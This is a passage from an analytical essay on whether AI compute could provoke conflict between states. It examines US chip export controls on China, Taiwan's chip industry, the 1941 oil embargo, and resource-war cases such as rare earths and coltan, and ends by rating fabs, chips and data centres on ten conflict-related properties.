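Officials in both countries have voiced alarm. John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House committee on competition with China, likened the rare earth controls to firing "a loaded gun at our economy" (Atlantic Council's *‘Don’t allow deception to become reality’ on Taiwan, says Congressman John Moolenaar*). China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule on rented compute and threatened countermeasures (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

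The law firm Morrison Foerster describes US chip export controls as an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to get the compute they need to develop leading AI models, for civilian as well as military purposes. If that is right, China is correct to think that the controls are meant to hold it back, and is not just misreading a protective step. Better communication can help when two states misunderstand each other, but it is less likely to help here because their aims conflict.

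China has sometimes, but not always, matched American restrictions with its own. Its mineral ban of December 2024 closely followed an American step, and the restrictions on both sides grew during 2025. Both governments then used them in negotiations. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, China suspended the ban and the wider rare earth controls. On 24 November 2026, five days after the rule on rented compute took effect, it extended the suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In a security dilemma, we would expect China to reinstate the ban instead. But a two-month extension is a weak commitment, and China still requires licences for these minerals and forbids their export to American military users.

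China's treatment of the H200 is the best evidence that it is not acting in haste. A government that expected to lose the AI race within a few years would have reason to import every powerful chip it could get. Beijing instead accepted a shortage in the hope of building a stronger domestic industry. It may also distrust American chips, and it knows that its companies can use some of them abroad, so its refusal of the H200 does not prove that its leaders feel safe. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) interprets as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. The paper warns, however, that talk of a race could still push China into one.

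China's military moves around Taiwan have followed political events rather than US restrictions on chip exports. China held large exercises around the island in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited, and in May 2024, after Taiwan's new president took office. It held more in December 2025, days after the US announced an $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan. No comparable exercise followed the US chip export rules of October 2022 or October 2023. A large Chinese fleet gathered near Taiwan about a week after the rules of December 2024, but Taiwan's president had just stopped in Hawaii and Guam, and Beijing usually protests such visits.

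American military support for Taiwan is more closely connected to chips. Moolenaar cites the island's role in supply chains as one reason to defend it, along with American credibility in the region. But the United States has armed Taiwan for decades, so there is little sign yet that chips have changed its behavior.

### What chips add to the dispute over Taiwan

The dispute over Taiwan began long before the island made advanced chips. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, and fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. TSMC was founded in 1987 and did not overtake Intel in the most advanced processes until the late 2010s. China would claim Taiwan even if the island made no chips, so the useful question is whether chips make an attack more or less likely.

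According to the best-known argument, the "silicon shield," Taiwan's chip industry makes a Chinese attack less likely because an attack would cut off chips that China needs and give other countries a strong reason to defend the island. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Taiwan's government is extending this idea from chips to drones. Export controls have weakened the argument as it applies to AI, since China already gets few advanced AI chips from TSMC. But Chinese companies still buy many other chips from Taiwan, so an attack would still harm them financially.

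TSMC is spending about $250 billion on ten plants in the United States. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Lyle Goldstein (2026), of the think tank Defense Priorities, says this may come to look like a large bribe to make Washington protect Taiwan. He thinks guarding chip factories cannot justify a war with a nuclear power.

The shield and the trap are largely the same thing, because China is deterred by the expectation that the United States would fight. Whether the shield makes Americans safer depends on how much it reduces the chance of a Chinese attack. Suppose that without the shield China has a 2 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, and the United States would join the war half the time. The American risk of war is then 1 per cent. Suppose that with the shield the United States would join 90 per cent of the time. The American risk falls to 0.9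 per cent if the shield cuts the chance of an attack to 1 per cent, but rises to 1.35 per cent if the shield cuts it only to 1.5 per cent.

Goldstein's point about the new plants is less convincing. In the long run, American production should make the United States less dependent on Taiwan and therefore less likely to fight for it. For the next few years, though, the plants will do little to reduce that dependence. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are in mass production in Arizona, but they go to Taiwan for packaging, and TSMC does not expect to open its advanced packaging plant in Arizona until 2029 (UDN's *美國AI命脈緊繫台灣 美前眾議員籲「加快軍售」*).

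### An American lead as a reason to attack early

Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who now runs the defence business of the software company Palantir, thinks AI could make China attack Taiwan sooner. World Journal's *美前議員示警：AI競賽恐促習近平奪台 拿台積電挾持全球* reports that he told a defence conference in Indiana on 28 October 2026 that if the United States was far ahead in AI, this would be Xi's moment to stop it, because China might never catch up later. China could do so by seizing TSMC or disabling it. His reasoning follows the same logic as Fearon's argument about the declining state.

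*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports one step of Gallagher's argument. It claims that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West depends on Taiwanese chips while China is investing heavily in its own. On this view, an invasion could give China a decisive lead.

Gallagher's argument is stronger if China wants to shut down Taiwan's fabs than if it wants to use them. Suppose Beijing values control of Taiwan at 100, puts its chance of winning at 30 per cent, and expects losses of 60 from the war. The war is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 60 = −30. If working fabs would add 40 to the value of winning, the war is worth 0.3 × 140 − 60 = −18, so Beijing still has no reason to attack. But if slowing American AI is worth 40 and the fabs would stop whether China won or lost, the war is worth 30 + 40 − 60 = 10. A low chance of victory therefore deters China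 much less if it mainly wants to deny chips to its rival.

These numbers are invented, and the argument depends heavily on what Xi believes about AI. He would have to think that the American lead was about to become permanent because of new chips from Taiwan, and that a war would hurt him less than falling behind. Gallagher's view of the lead is less definite than his speech suggests. A month earlier he had called it narrow in the Wall Street Journal, according to Newtalk's *美前眾議員指AI產業受台海關係牽動 籲加速對台軍售* (2026). A narrow lead could still alarm Xi if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, which is the turning point Gallagher has in mind.

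He compares that turning point to the arrival of nuclear weapons in the 1940s, but the comparison weakens his case. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union spied on the American programme and built its own bomb rather than attacking to prevent the Americans from building more. The United States did not attack to keep its monopoly. This is only one case, and an imperfect one, because the Soviet Union was exhausted by war and could not have reached American bomb factories, whereas Taiwan's fabs are well within range of Chinese missiles. But it does show that a state can respond to a frightening technological gap by trying to catch up.

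Chinese officials' statements give Gallagher little support. An embassy spokesman answered him by calling Taiwan an internal Chinese matter and recommending closer cooperation between chip companies on both sides of the strait. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the official Chinese account quoted Trump as saying that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). The Chinese account did not mention AI chips. But officials would be unlikely to announce that they wanted to stop TSMC, and the claim of sovereignty gives them a better justification for any attack.

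Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a state-backed think tank, said in a May 2022 speech that China must recover Taiwan and seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. Her statement fits Copeland's theory well, since she made seizure conditional on a cutoff. She does not speak for the Chinese government, and China has not seized TSMC in response to the narrower controls on AI chips that Washington imposed five months later.

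Specialists worry more about pressure short of an invasion. CSIS surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts for a January 2024 report. Most thought China could blockade Taiwan, but far fewer thought it could carry out an invasion. In March 2026 American intelligence agencies judged that an attack would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美企防务主管：AI竞争或增强北京攻台动机*. These judgements concern China's capabilities and don't address whether chips affect its intentions.

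Gallagher's employer sells software to the Pentagon, and he wants faster arms sales to Taiwan, so he has a commercial and political interest in the threat being taken seriously. His argument still deserves attention because it does not depend on China running any captured machines. The main evidence against it is that Xi has not let in the H200s stocked in Hong Kong, as he probably would have if he already believed China was about to fall permanently behind. The argument would become stronger if Beijing suddenly began buying every chip it could, particularly before 2029, while American AI still depends on Taiwan for packaging.

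### How chip controls differ from the 1941 oil embargo

People who fear that chip controls could provoke a war often recall that Japan attacked the United States little more than four months after losing its American oil. The United States tightened its restrictions on both Japan and China in stages, and it restricted the means of making fuel and chips as well as the products themselves. In December 1939 it asked American companies to stop giving Japan the know-how to make high-quality aviation fuel, much as it now denies China the tools to make advanced chips.

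Cutting off chips works much more slowly than cutting off oil. Japan's oil stocks would have lasted about 18 months in a larger war. If China received no new AI chips and 5 per cent of its installed ones failed each year, about 93 per cent would still be running after 18 months. China would still fall behind its rivals, whose compute would grow about sixfold in that time if it kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. That might frighten Chinese leaders, but they would have time to negotiate or find substitutes.

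China also has better substitutes than Japan had. Japan's synthetic fuel programme fell far short of its targets. China can use domestic chips, write more efficient software, smuggle chips, and rent smaller amounts of compute abroad. The United States has been removing some of these options, most recently by limiting rentals, and this makes China's position somewhat more like Japan's in 1941.

The most important difference is that Japan's warships could not leave port without oil, while China's ships, aircraft and missiles work without new AI chips. A Chinese military laboratory that needs some can probably get a few thousand through smugglers. Chip controls may still leave China's forces weaker in ten years, if AI becomes as important to armies as many people expect. But a state that fears being weaker in ten years has much less reason to attack at once than one whose navy is about to run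 out of fuel.

Japan could restore its oil supply only by accepting American terms that included withdrawing from China. The United States has attached security conditions to sales of the H200 chip to China, but it has not demanded a comparable concession. China has also kept out most of the chips it could have bought, whereas Japan spent months trying to buy more oil.

A much broader cutoff would be more dangerous. If the United States and its allies stopped selling China ordinary chips as well, Chinese factories that make cars, phones and machinery would run short within weeks or months. Such a cutoff would be closer to the sanctions Chen Wenling had in mind, and it would leave Beijing less time to adapt.

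Confusion in Washington could also make the controls harsher than the president intends, as may have happened in 1941. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, although BIS belongs to the Commerce Department. Days before the rule appeared, the treasury secretary had complained of delays at Commerce, and Trump told reporters that he did not want to insult China just before his visit, according to Head Topics. This gives Chinese leaders little reassurance about what they will be able to buy next year. The summits have helped a little by producing an agreement to improve communication about AI risks and a trade truce that lasts until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

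### Data centres in the Gulf war

CSIS had warned of attacks on Gulf data centres, and they came soon after the war with Iran began. Amazon reported in March 2026 that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain.

Compute is a target in the war but not a cause of it. The United States and Israel did not attack Iran to gain computing power, and Iran was already under attack when the drones hit. Armies have long bombed railways and power stations in wars that began for other reasons.

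## What makes a resource conflict-prone, and how compute compares

Researchers who compare resources think that physical differences between them affect who fights over a resource and how. For example, a militia in a diamond field can dig up diamonds by hand and carry them away, while a data centre cannot be moved and a few drones can put it out of action. Most of these researchers studied civil wars, so we have to check their findings against wars between states before applying them to compute.

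### Loot and prizes

Le Billon (2001), in *The political ecology of war*, argues that the presence of a resource does not by itself predict conflict. He puts more weight on how far people depend on it and how easily armed groups can loot it. He also sorts resources by how they are spread. Point resources, such as oil and deep mines, lie in small areas and need expensive equipment. Diffuse resources, such as timber, crops and river-bed diamonds, lie over wide areas where many people can gather them. In a later chapter, *The Geography of “Resource Wars”*, he links each type to a kind of conflict:

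| | Point resource | Diffuse resource |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the centre of power** | Coups and fights for the state (oil in Congo-Brazzaville) | Peasant revolts (coffee in El Salvador) |
| **Far from it** | Secession (oil in Biafra) | Warlordism (diamonds in Sierra Leone) |

Oil companies deal only with recognised governments, so rebels who want oil money usually have to take the capital or form a new state. Rebels can sell diamonds without such recognition. In Angola, the government funded itself with offshore oil that rebels could not reach, while UNITA earned up to $3 billion from diamonds in the 1990s.

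A resource is lootable if a small group with little equipment can extract, carry and sell it. In *What Do We Know about Natural Resources and Civil War?*, Ross (2004) reviewed 14 statistical studies and many case studies. He concluded that lootable goods such as gemstones and drugs tend to lengthen civil wars but do not make them more likely to start. He also concluded that oil makes civil wars more likely to start, particularly separatist ones.

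The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler had linked civil war to raw materials in general. They put the risk of civil war at 23 per cent for a country whose raw material exports equal 26 per cent of its GDP, and at 0.5 per cent for a similar country with no such exports. Fearon, in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, found that small changes to the sample undermined this result. He thinks any link is due to oil, because oil makes control of the state more tempting and oil producers tend to have weaker governments than other countries with similar incomes. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, also singles out petroleum, and links it to conflict only in poor and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

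AI chips resemble lootable resources in their value by weight. A plug-in Nvidia card that sells for roughly $30,000 weighs less than 2 kilograms, so it is worth more than $15,000 a kilogram. Le Billon gives 1990s prices of $20 to $500,000 a kilogram for river-bed gems and minerals, and 12 cents a kilogram for oil. But chips are useful only to someone who can run them, and a militia would find them awkward to use as currency. For a state under export controls, lootability probably makes war less likely, because smugglers can bring in some of the chips the state cannot buy legally.

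### China, Japan and rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. In 2010 China supplied over 90 per cent of them. On 7 September that year, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later, Japanese companies reported that rare earth shipments from China had stopped. Japan soon released the captain, but delays continued into November. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, dates the stoppage from 21 September to 20 November.

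China denied ordering a ban, and some researchers believe the denial. In July, China had cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent. The French think tank Ifri pointed out at the time that exporters were quickly using up the quota, so sales to Japan might have fallen even without a ban. Others have argued that Japan's import figures do not fit an embargo.

Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, reply that the trade data are too coarse to settle the matter. The figures combine cheap metals such as cerium with scarce heavy rare earths, and a price rise can hide a fall in volume. If shipments drop by 40 per cent while the price rises by 67 per cent, their value hardly changes. A stoppage that starts on 21 September also affects only the last third of that month's trade.

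This reply is less convincing for October, because a complete ban until 20 November would have removed a whole month of Chinese shipments, which even crude data should show. The data are therefore evidence against a total two-month embargo, but not against a short stop followed by selective delays.

Companies' reports fit the second possibility. Japan's trade ministry surveyed 152 firms, and all 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported trouble. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018) reports that 45 per cent said customs had held their goods and 35 per cent said officials had refused them export licences. These firms had a reason to exaggerate, and more than half of those surveyed did not reply. But traders also said in September that the quota should last until at least late October. An informal order to customs officials is the most likely explanation.

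Japan responded by looking for other supplies and offering about 42 billion yen ($513 million) in subsidies. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 127 were for recycling, substitutes or using less, and only seven were for finding new suppliers.

Vekasi measures the result with an index that is 0 when one country supplies everything and approaches 1 when many share the market. The index is roughly 1 minus the sum of the squared market shares. If China supplies 90 per cent and one other country 10 per cent, it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. If China supplies 60 per cent and two others 20 per cent each, it is 0.56. Japan's index rose from about 0.2 before 2010 to about 0.6. The US index also rose between 2010 and 2012 but then fell to about 0.4.

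She concludes that quotas and prices cannot fully explain Japan's shift, since American buyers faced the same quotas but were not singled out. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Japan was the largest importer and had more reason to diversify anyway. It also shows that Japan reacted to what it saw as coercion, but does not prove that Beijing ordered a ban.

Gholz, who thinks markets can replace most lost oil, takes a similar view of rare earths. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), he argues that market forces quickly corrected the vulnerability and that China's leverage was fleeting. That now looks too optimistic. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from over 90 per cent to 58 per cent within a decade, according to Quartz, but Metals Mine's *China Strong-Armed Japan Over Rare Earths* puts it at about 70 per cent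 in 2024. China still mines about 61 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Human Progress' *China’s Rare Earths Aren’t as Rare as You Think*, and refines an even larger share. Its recent controls have given it real bargaining power over the United States.

Japan did not threaten force to get its supplies back. China was using rare earths to pressure Japan in a dispute over islands. When China restricted exports to Japan again in January 2026, after Japanese remarks about Taiwan, the Japanese government said its stockpiles could cushion a short disruption, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. Rare earths are easy to stockpile because industry needs so little of them. China's entire export quota for 2010 was about 30,000 tonnes, roughly the weight of the oil that passed through the Strait of Hormuz every 15 minutes before the 2026 war.

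China itself depends on Myanmar for heavy rare earths, and *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) calls this dependence a strategic vulnerability. In 2024 rebels captured the main mining area, close to the Chinese border. The findings on oilfields near borders suggest that an invasion was likely there, since the deposits were valuable and the neighbour was weak. China closed a border crossing instead. All the ore goes to China, so whoever holds the mines has to sell to Chinese buyers, and China has little to gain by seizing the mines.

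### Coltan and Rwanda's role in Congo

The conflict in eastern Congo comes closer to a resource war between states. The region produces coltan, an ore of tantalum, which is a metal used in small electronic components called capacitors. Miners can dig coltan with shovels and wash it in streams, so an armed group can profit from it without engineers.

Rwanda's army invaded Congo in 1996 and again in 1998, saying it was pursuing militias responsible for the 1994 genocide. In 2000, demand from electronics makers raised the price of tantalum several-fold. United Nations investigators estimated in 2001 that the Rwandan army was exporting at least 100 tonnes of coltan, the ore of tantalum, a month. At $200 a kilogram, that would bring in $360 million over 18 months. They estimated the army's profit after costs at $250 million or more.

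The price boom came too late to have caused either invasion, but it gave the army a reason to stay, and it stayed until 2002. Ross found that lootable goods similarly prolong civil wars that began for other reasons. Le Billon writes that coltan, gold, diamonds and timber both motivate and finance the groups that keep the conflict going.

In 2024 the M23, a Congolese rebel group, captured the mines at Rubaya, which produce about 15 per cent of the world's coltan. UN experts reported that the group was collecting at least $800,000 a month in taxes on this coltan. At least 120 tonnes a month crossed into Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local ore. The experts also estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were fighting alongside the M23. Rwanda denies backing the group and says it is defending its border.

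The M23 took Goma and Bukavu, the region's two largest cities, in early 2025. The presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington that December, and the United States signed a minerals partnership with Congo the same day. Within a week, the M23 captured another city, Uvira. It left Uvira in January 2026 but kept Rubaya, where a mine collapse killed more than 200 people later that month.

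This would be a resource war if minerals were a main reason for Rwanda's involvement. They may be, but Rwanda also has an enemy militia across the border and wants influence in the region. The tax on Rubaya's coltan raises only about $10 million a year, although the ore's exporters earn more. Either way, the case shows that a state can profit for years from a neighbour's minerals when the mining is simple and nobody can tell where the ore came from.

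### Ten properties

Research on these resources suggests ten properties that could make a resource more likely to lead states to use force against each other. The evidence is much better for some of these properties than for others.

- **Fixed location.** An army can hold a mine or an oilfield because the owner cannot move it. Le Billon adds that mining companies often pay whoever controls the area, whereas manufacturers can relocate. The evidence is moderate, and comes mainly from the study of oilfields near borders.
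- **Concentration.** If a few places supply nearly everyone, taking or stopping one of them can shift the balance between states. The evidence is weak, because few resources are concentrated enough to compare.
- **Ease of capture intact.** Damage reduces what a conqueror gains. The histories of oil support this fairly well, but give less reason to think that leaders always foresee the damage.
- **Ease of operation.** A captor gains more if it can run what it takes without outside help. The evidence is good for the length of civil wars and moderate for conquest, since Liberman and Brooks disagree about modern industry.
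- **Lack of substitutes.** A state that can use something else has less need to fight. The evidence is moderate but comes mostly from single cases, such as South Africa making fuel from coal.
- **Difficulty of storage.** Stocks give a state time to negotiate. The evidence is weak, because dwindling stocks can also set a deadline for war, as they did for Japan in 1941.
- **Slow new supply.** A shortage that lasts for years gives leaders more reason to despair of peaceful remedies. The evidence is weak and mostly theoretical.
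- **Military necessity.** A state that cannot defend itself without a resource will take larger risks to get it. Kelanic's cases provide moderate support, but there are few of them.
- **A closed market.** A state that can buy a resource has little reason to seize it. The evidence is fairly strong, although American forces were protecting the oil market for much of the period.
- **Power to deny a rival.** An attacker may gain by stopping a supply that it cannot use. States have often done this during wars, but there is little evidence of their starting a war for this reason.

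### Rating the resources

In the two tables below, "high" means the property makes force more likely. The ratings are judgements, and those for compute are from the perspective of a state under export controls, such as China.

| Property | Oil | River water | Rare minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed location** | High: fields cannot move | High: rivers keep their course | High: deposits cannot move |
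| **Concentration** | Medium: many producers, but few sea routes | High: one upstream state can control the flow | High: China refines most rare earths |
| **Capture intact** | Medium: the oil survives, but equipment burns | Medium: the water survives, but dams may not | High for coltan pits; low for refineries |
| **Ease of operation** | Medium: needs engineers and investment | High: dams need few foreign inputs | High for coltan; medium for rare earths, which need specialists |
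| **Lack of substitutes** | High: vehicles cannot switch fuel quickly | High: crops need water | Medium: makers can use less, within limits |
| **Difficulty of storage** | Medium: stocks last for months | Medium: depends on reservoirs | Low: large stocks take little space |
| **Slow new supply** | Medium: idle wells restart fast, new fields take years | High: no one can build another river | Medium: some plants open in two years, whole supply chains take longer |
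| **Military necessity** | High: armies run on fuel | Low: armies need little | Medium: weapons need small amounts |
| **Closed market** | Low: most states can buy | High: states rarely sell river water | Medium: open until a government restricts exports |
| **Power to deny** | Medium: sellers can reroute oil | Medium: requires large dams | High for rare earths; low for coltan |

The table needs three columns for compute because a chip factory, a chip and a data centre differ about as much as an oilfield, a barrel of oil and a power station.

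| Property | Fabs and toolmakers | Finished chips | Data centres and their power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed location** | Medium: plants stay put, but new ones can go elsewhere | Low: one aircraft can carry thousands | Medium: the building stays, the chips can leave |
| **Concentration** | High: TSMC and ASML dominate | Low: many owners and warehouses | Medium: mostly American, but at many sites |
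| **Capture intact** | Low: machines are fragile and owners can disable them | High: small and fairly sturdy | Medium: power and cooling are easy to damage |
| **Ease of operation** | Low: needs foreign parts, chemicals and experts | High: many companies can run them | High: needs common skills and electricity |
| **Lack of substitutes** | High: few other plants make comparable chips | Medium: older chips and better software help | Medium: users can rent elsewhere, within limits |
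| **Difficulty of storage** | High: chemicals expire and idle tools become outdated | Medium: chips keep, but lose value | Medium: chips last for years, but power must arrive constantly |
| **Slow new supply** | High: new fabs take years | High: output depends on the fabs | Medium: grid connections cause delays |
| **Military necessity** | Medium: weapons need many ordinary chips | Low for now: forces need few AI chips | Low for now: ships and missiles work without them |
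| **Closed market** | High: controls cover the best tools | High: sales of the best chips need licences | Medium: smaller rentals remain legal |
| **Power to deny** | High: one stoppage affects most buyers | Medium: controls stop deliveries, not chips in use | Medium: a strike works at once, but there are many sites |

The total of a resource's ratings is a poor guide to how often states fight over it. River water rates high on six properties and oil on only three, yet states have fought over water even less than over oil. One reason may be that armies hardly need river water. If so, military necessity should count for more than most of the other properties. It is also the rating most likely to change for compute.

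The properties also work in combination. To profit from capture, an attacker must take the resource intact, run it, and have no cheaper way to get it. A low rating on one of these can be enough to make capture unprofitable. For oil, the obstacle is usually that buying it on the open market is cheaper, but an embargo can remove that option, as Japan found in 1941. Fabs rate low on both capture and operation, and a total embargo would change neither rating. Coltan's only obstacle is that anyone can buy it, and Rwanda's traders still profit because getting it from Congo is cheaper than buying it on the world market.

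### What pulls compute each way

Three properties make conflict over compute more likely. Advanced chip production is concentrated near China, America's main rival. Replacing that production would take years. An attacker could deprive its rivals of most new chips even if it couldn't make any itself.

Fragile production, growing supply, obsolescence and efficiency gains tend to make compute less conflict-prone. The first three are good reasons not to capture it. But fragile fabs are also easy to shut down, which makes it more tempting to deny a rival their output. Growing supply and obsolescence similarly reduce the value of captured chips but make losing a year's deliveries more damaging to a rival.

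The effect of efficiency gains is harder to assess. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in 2025 that scarcity was pushing Chinese companies to find ways to use less compute. IAPS accepts this but denies that having less compute is an advantage. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, helped by both better chips and better algorithms. But developers with plenty of compute use better algorithms too, and train larger models with them.

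If the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, and better algorithms make every unit three times as useful, they have the equivalent of 225 and 45. China can now do anything that once took 45 units, but the United States still has five times as much compute. Efficiency gains are therefore much more reassuring to a state that needs AI good enough for a particular task, such as guiding a missile, than to one that fears its rival's lead.

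### If AI becomes decisive for military power

If leaders came to believe that a state with far more compute could defeat or disarm its rivals, the rating for military necessity would rise to high in all three compute columns. The market would probably close further too, since no price would persuade a government to sell a decisive weapon to an enemy. The ratings for capturing and running a fab would not change, so the extra danger would come mainly from states trying to deny compute to their rivals.

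An attacker's likely target would depend on how close its rival was to a decisive system. If the rival was months away and already had the chips it needed, stopping the fabs would do little, and the attacker would have to disable data centres on the rival's own soil. If the breakthrough seemed several years away, stopping the fabs could delay it.

The defender would also value its compute more. Suppose delaying a rival by a year is worth 20 to an attacker now, and the expected harm from retaliation is 60. If AI became decisive, the delay might be worth 80, which would make the attack worthwhile if the expected harm stayed at 60. But the rival would also be more willing to retaliate, and if that raised the expected harm to 100, the attack would still not be worthwhile. Nobody knows whether the gain or the harm would rise faster, and between nuclear powers the harm could far exceed any gain.

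### If fabs spread to more countries

Spreading chip fabs across more countries would make an attack on Taiwan less useful. If the world makes 100 units of advanced chips and 90 come from Taiwan, a blockade that stopped the island's fabs would leave other countries with 10. If Taiwan made only 30, the same blockade would leave them with 70. For the same effect, an attacker would have to strike several countries at once.

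China's own access would depend on where the new fabs were. Japan could escape some of its dependence on Chinese rare earths because producers in Australia and elsewhere were willing to sell to it. Fabs in Arizona or Japan would protect the United States against a Chinese attack, but China would remain cut off as long as they followed American export rules. Fabs in China, or in countries that ignored those rules, would ease the cutoff.

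The transition from concentrated to dispersed chip production could be more dangerous than either arrangement. An attacker that wanted to exploit the concentration in Taiwan would have a reason to act sooner, because its opportunity would shrink each year. The transition would also be slow, judging by Japan's experience with much cheaper mines and refineries. More fabs would not remove every chokepoint, because the most advanced ones would still need machines from ASML.
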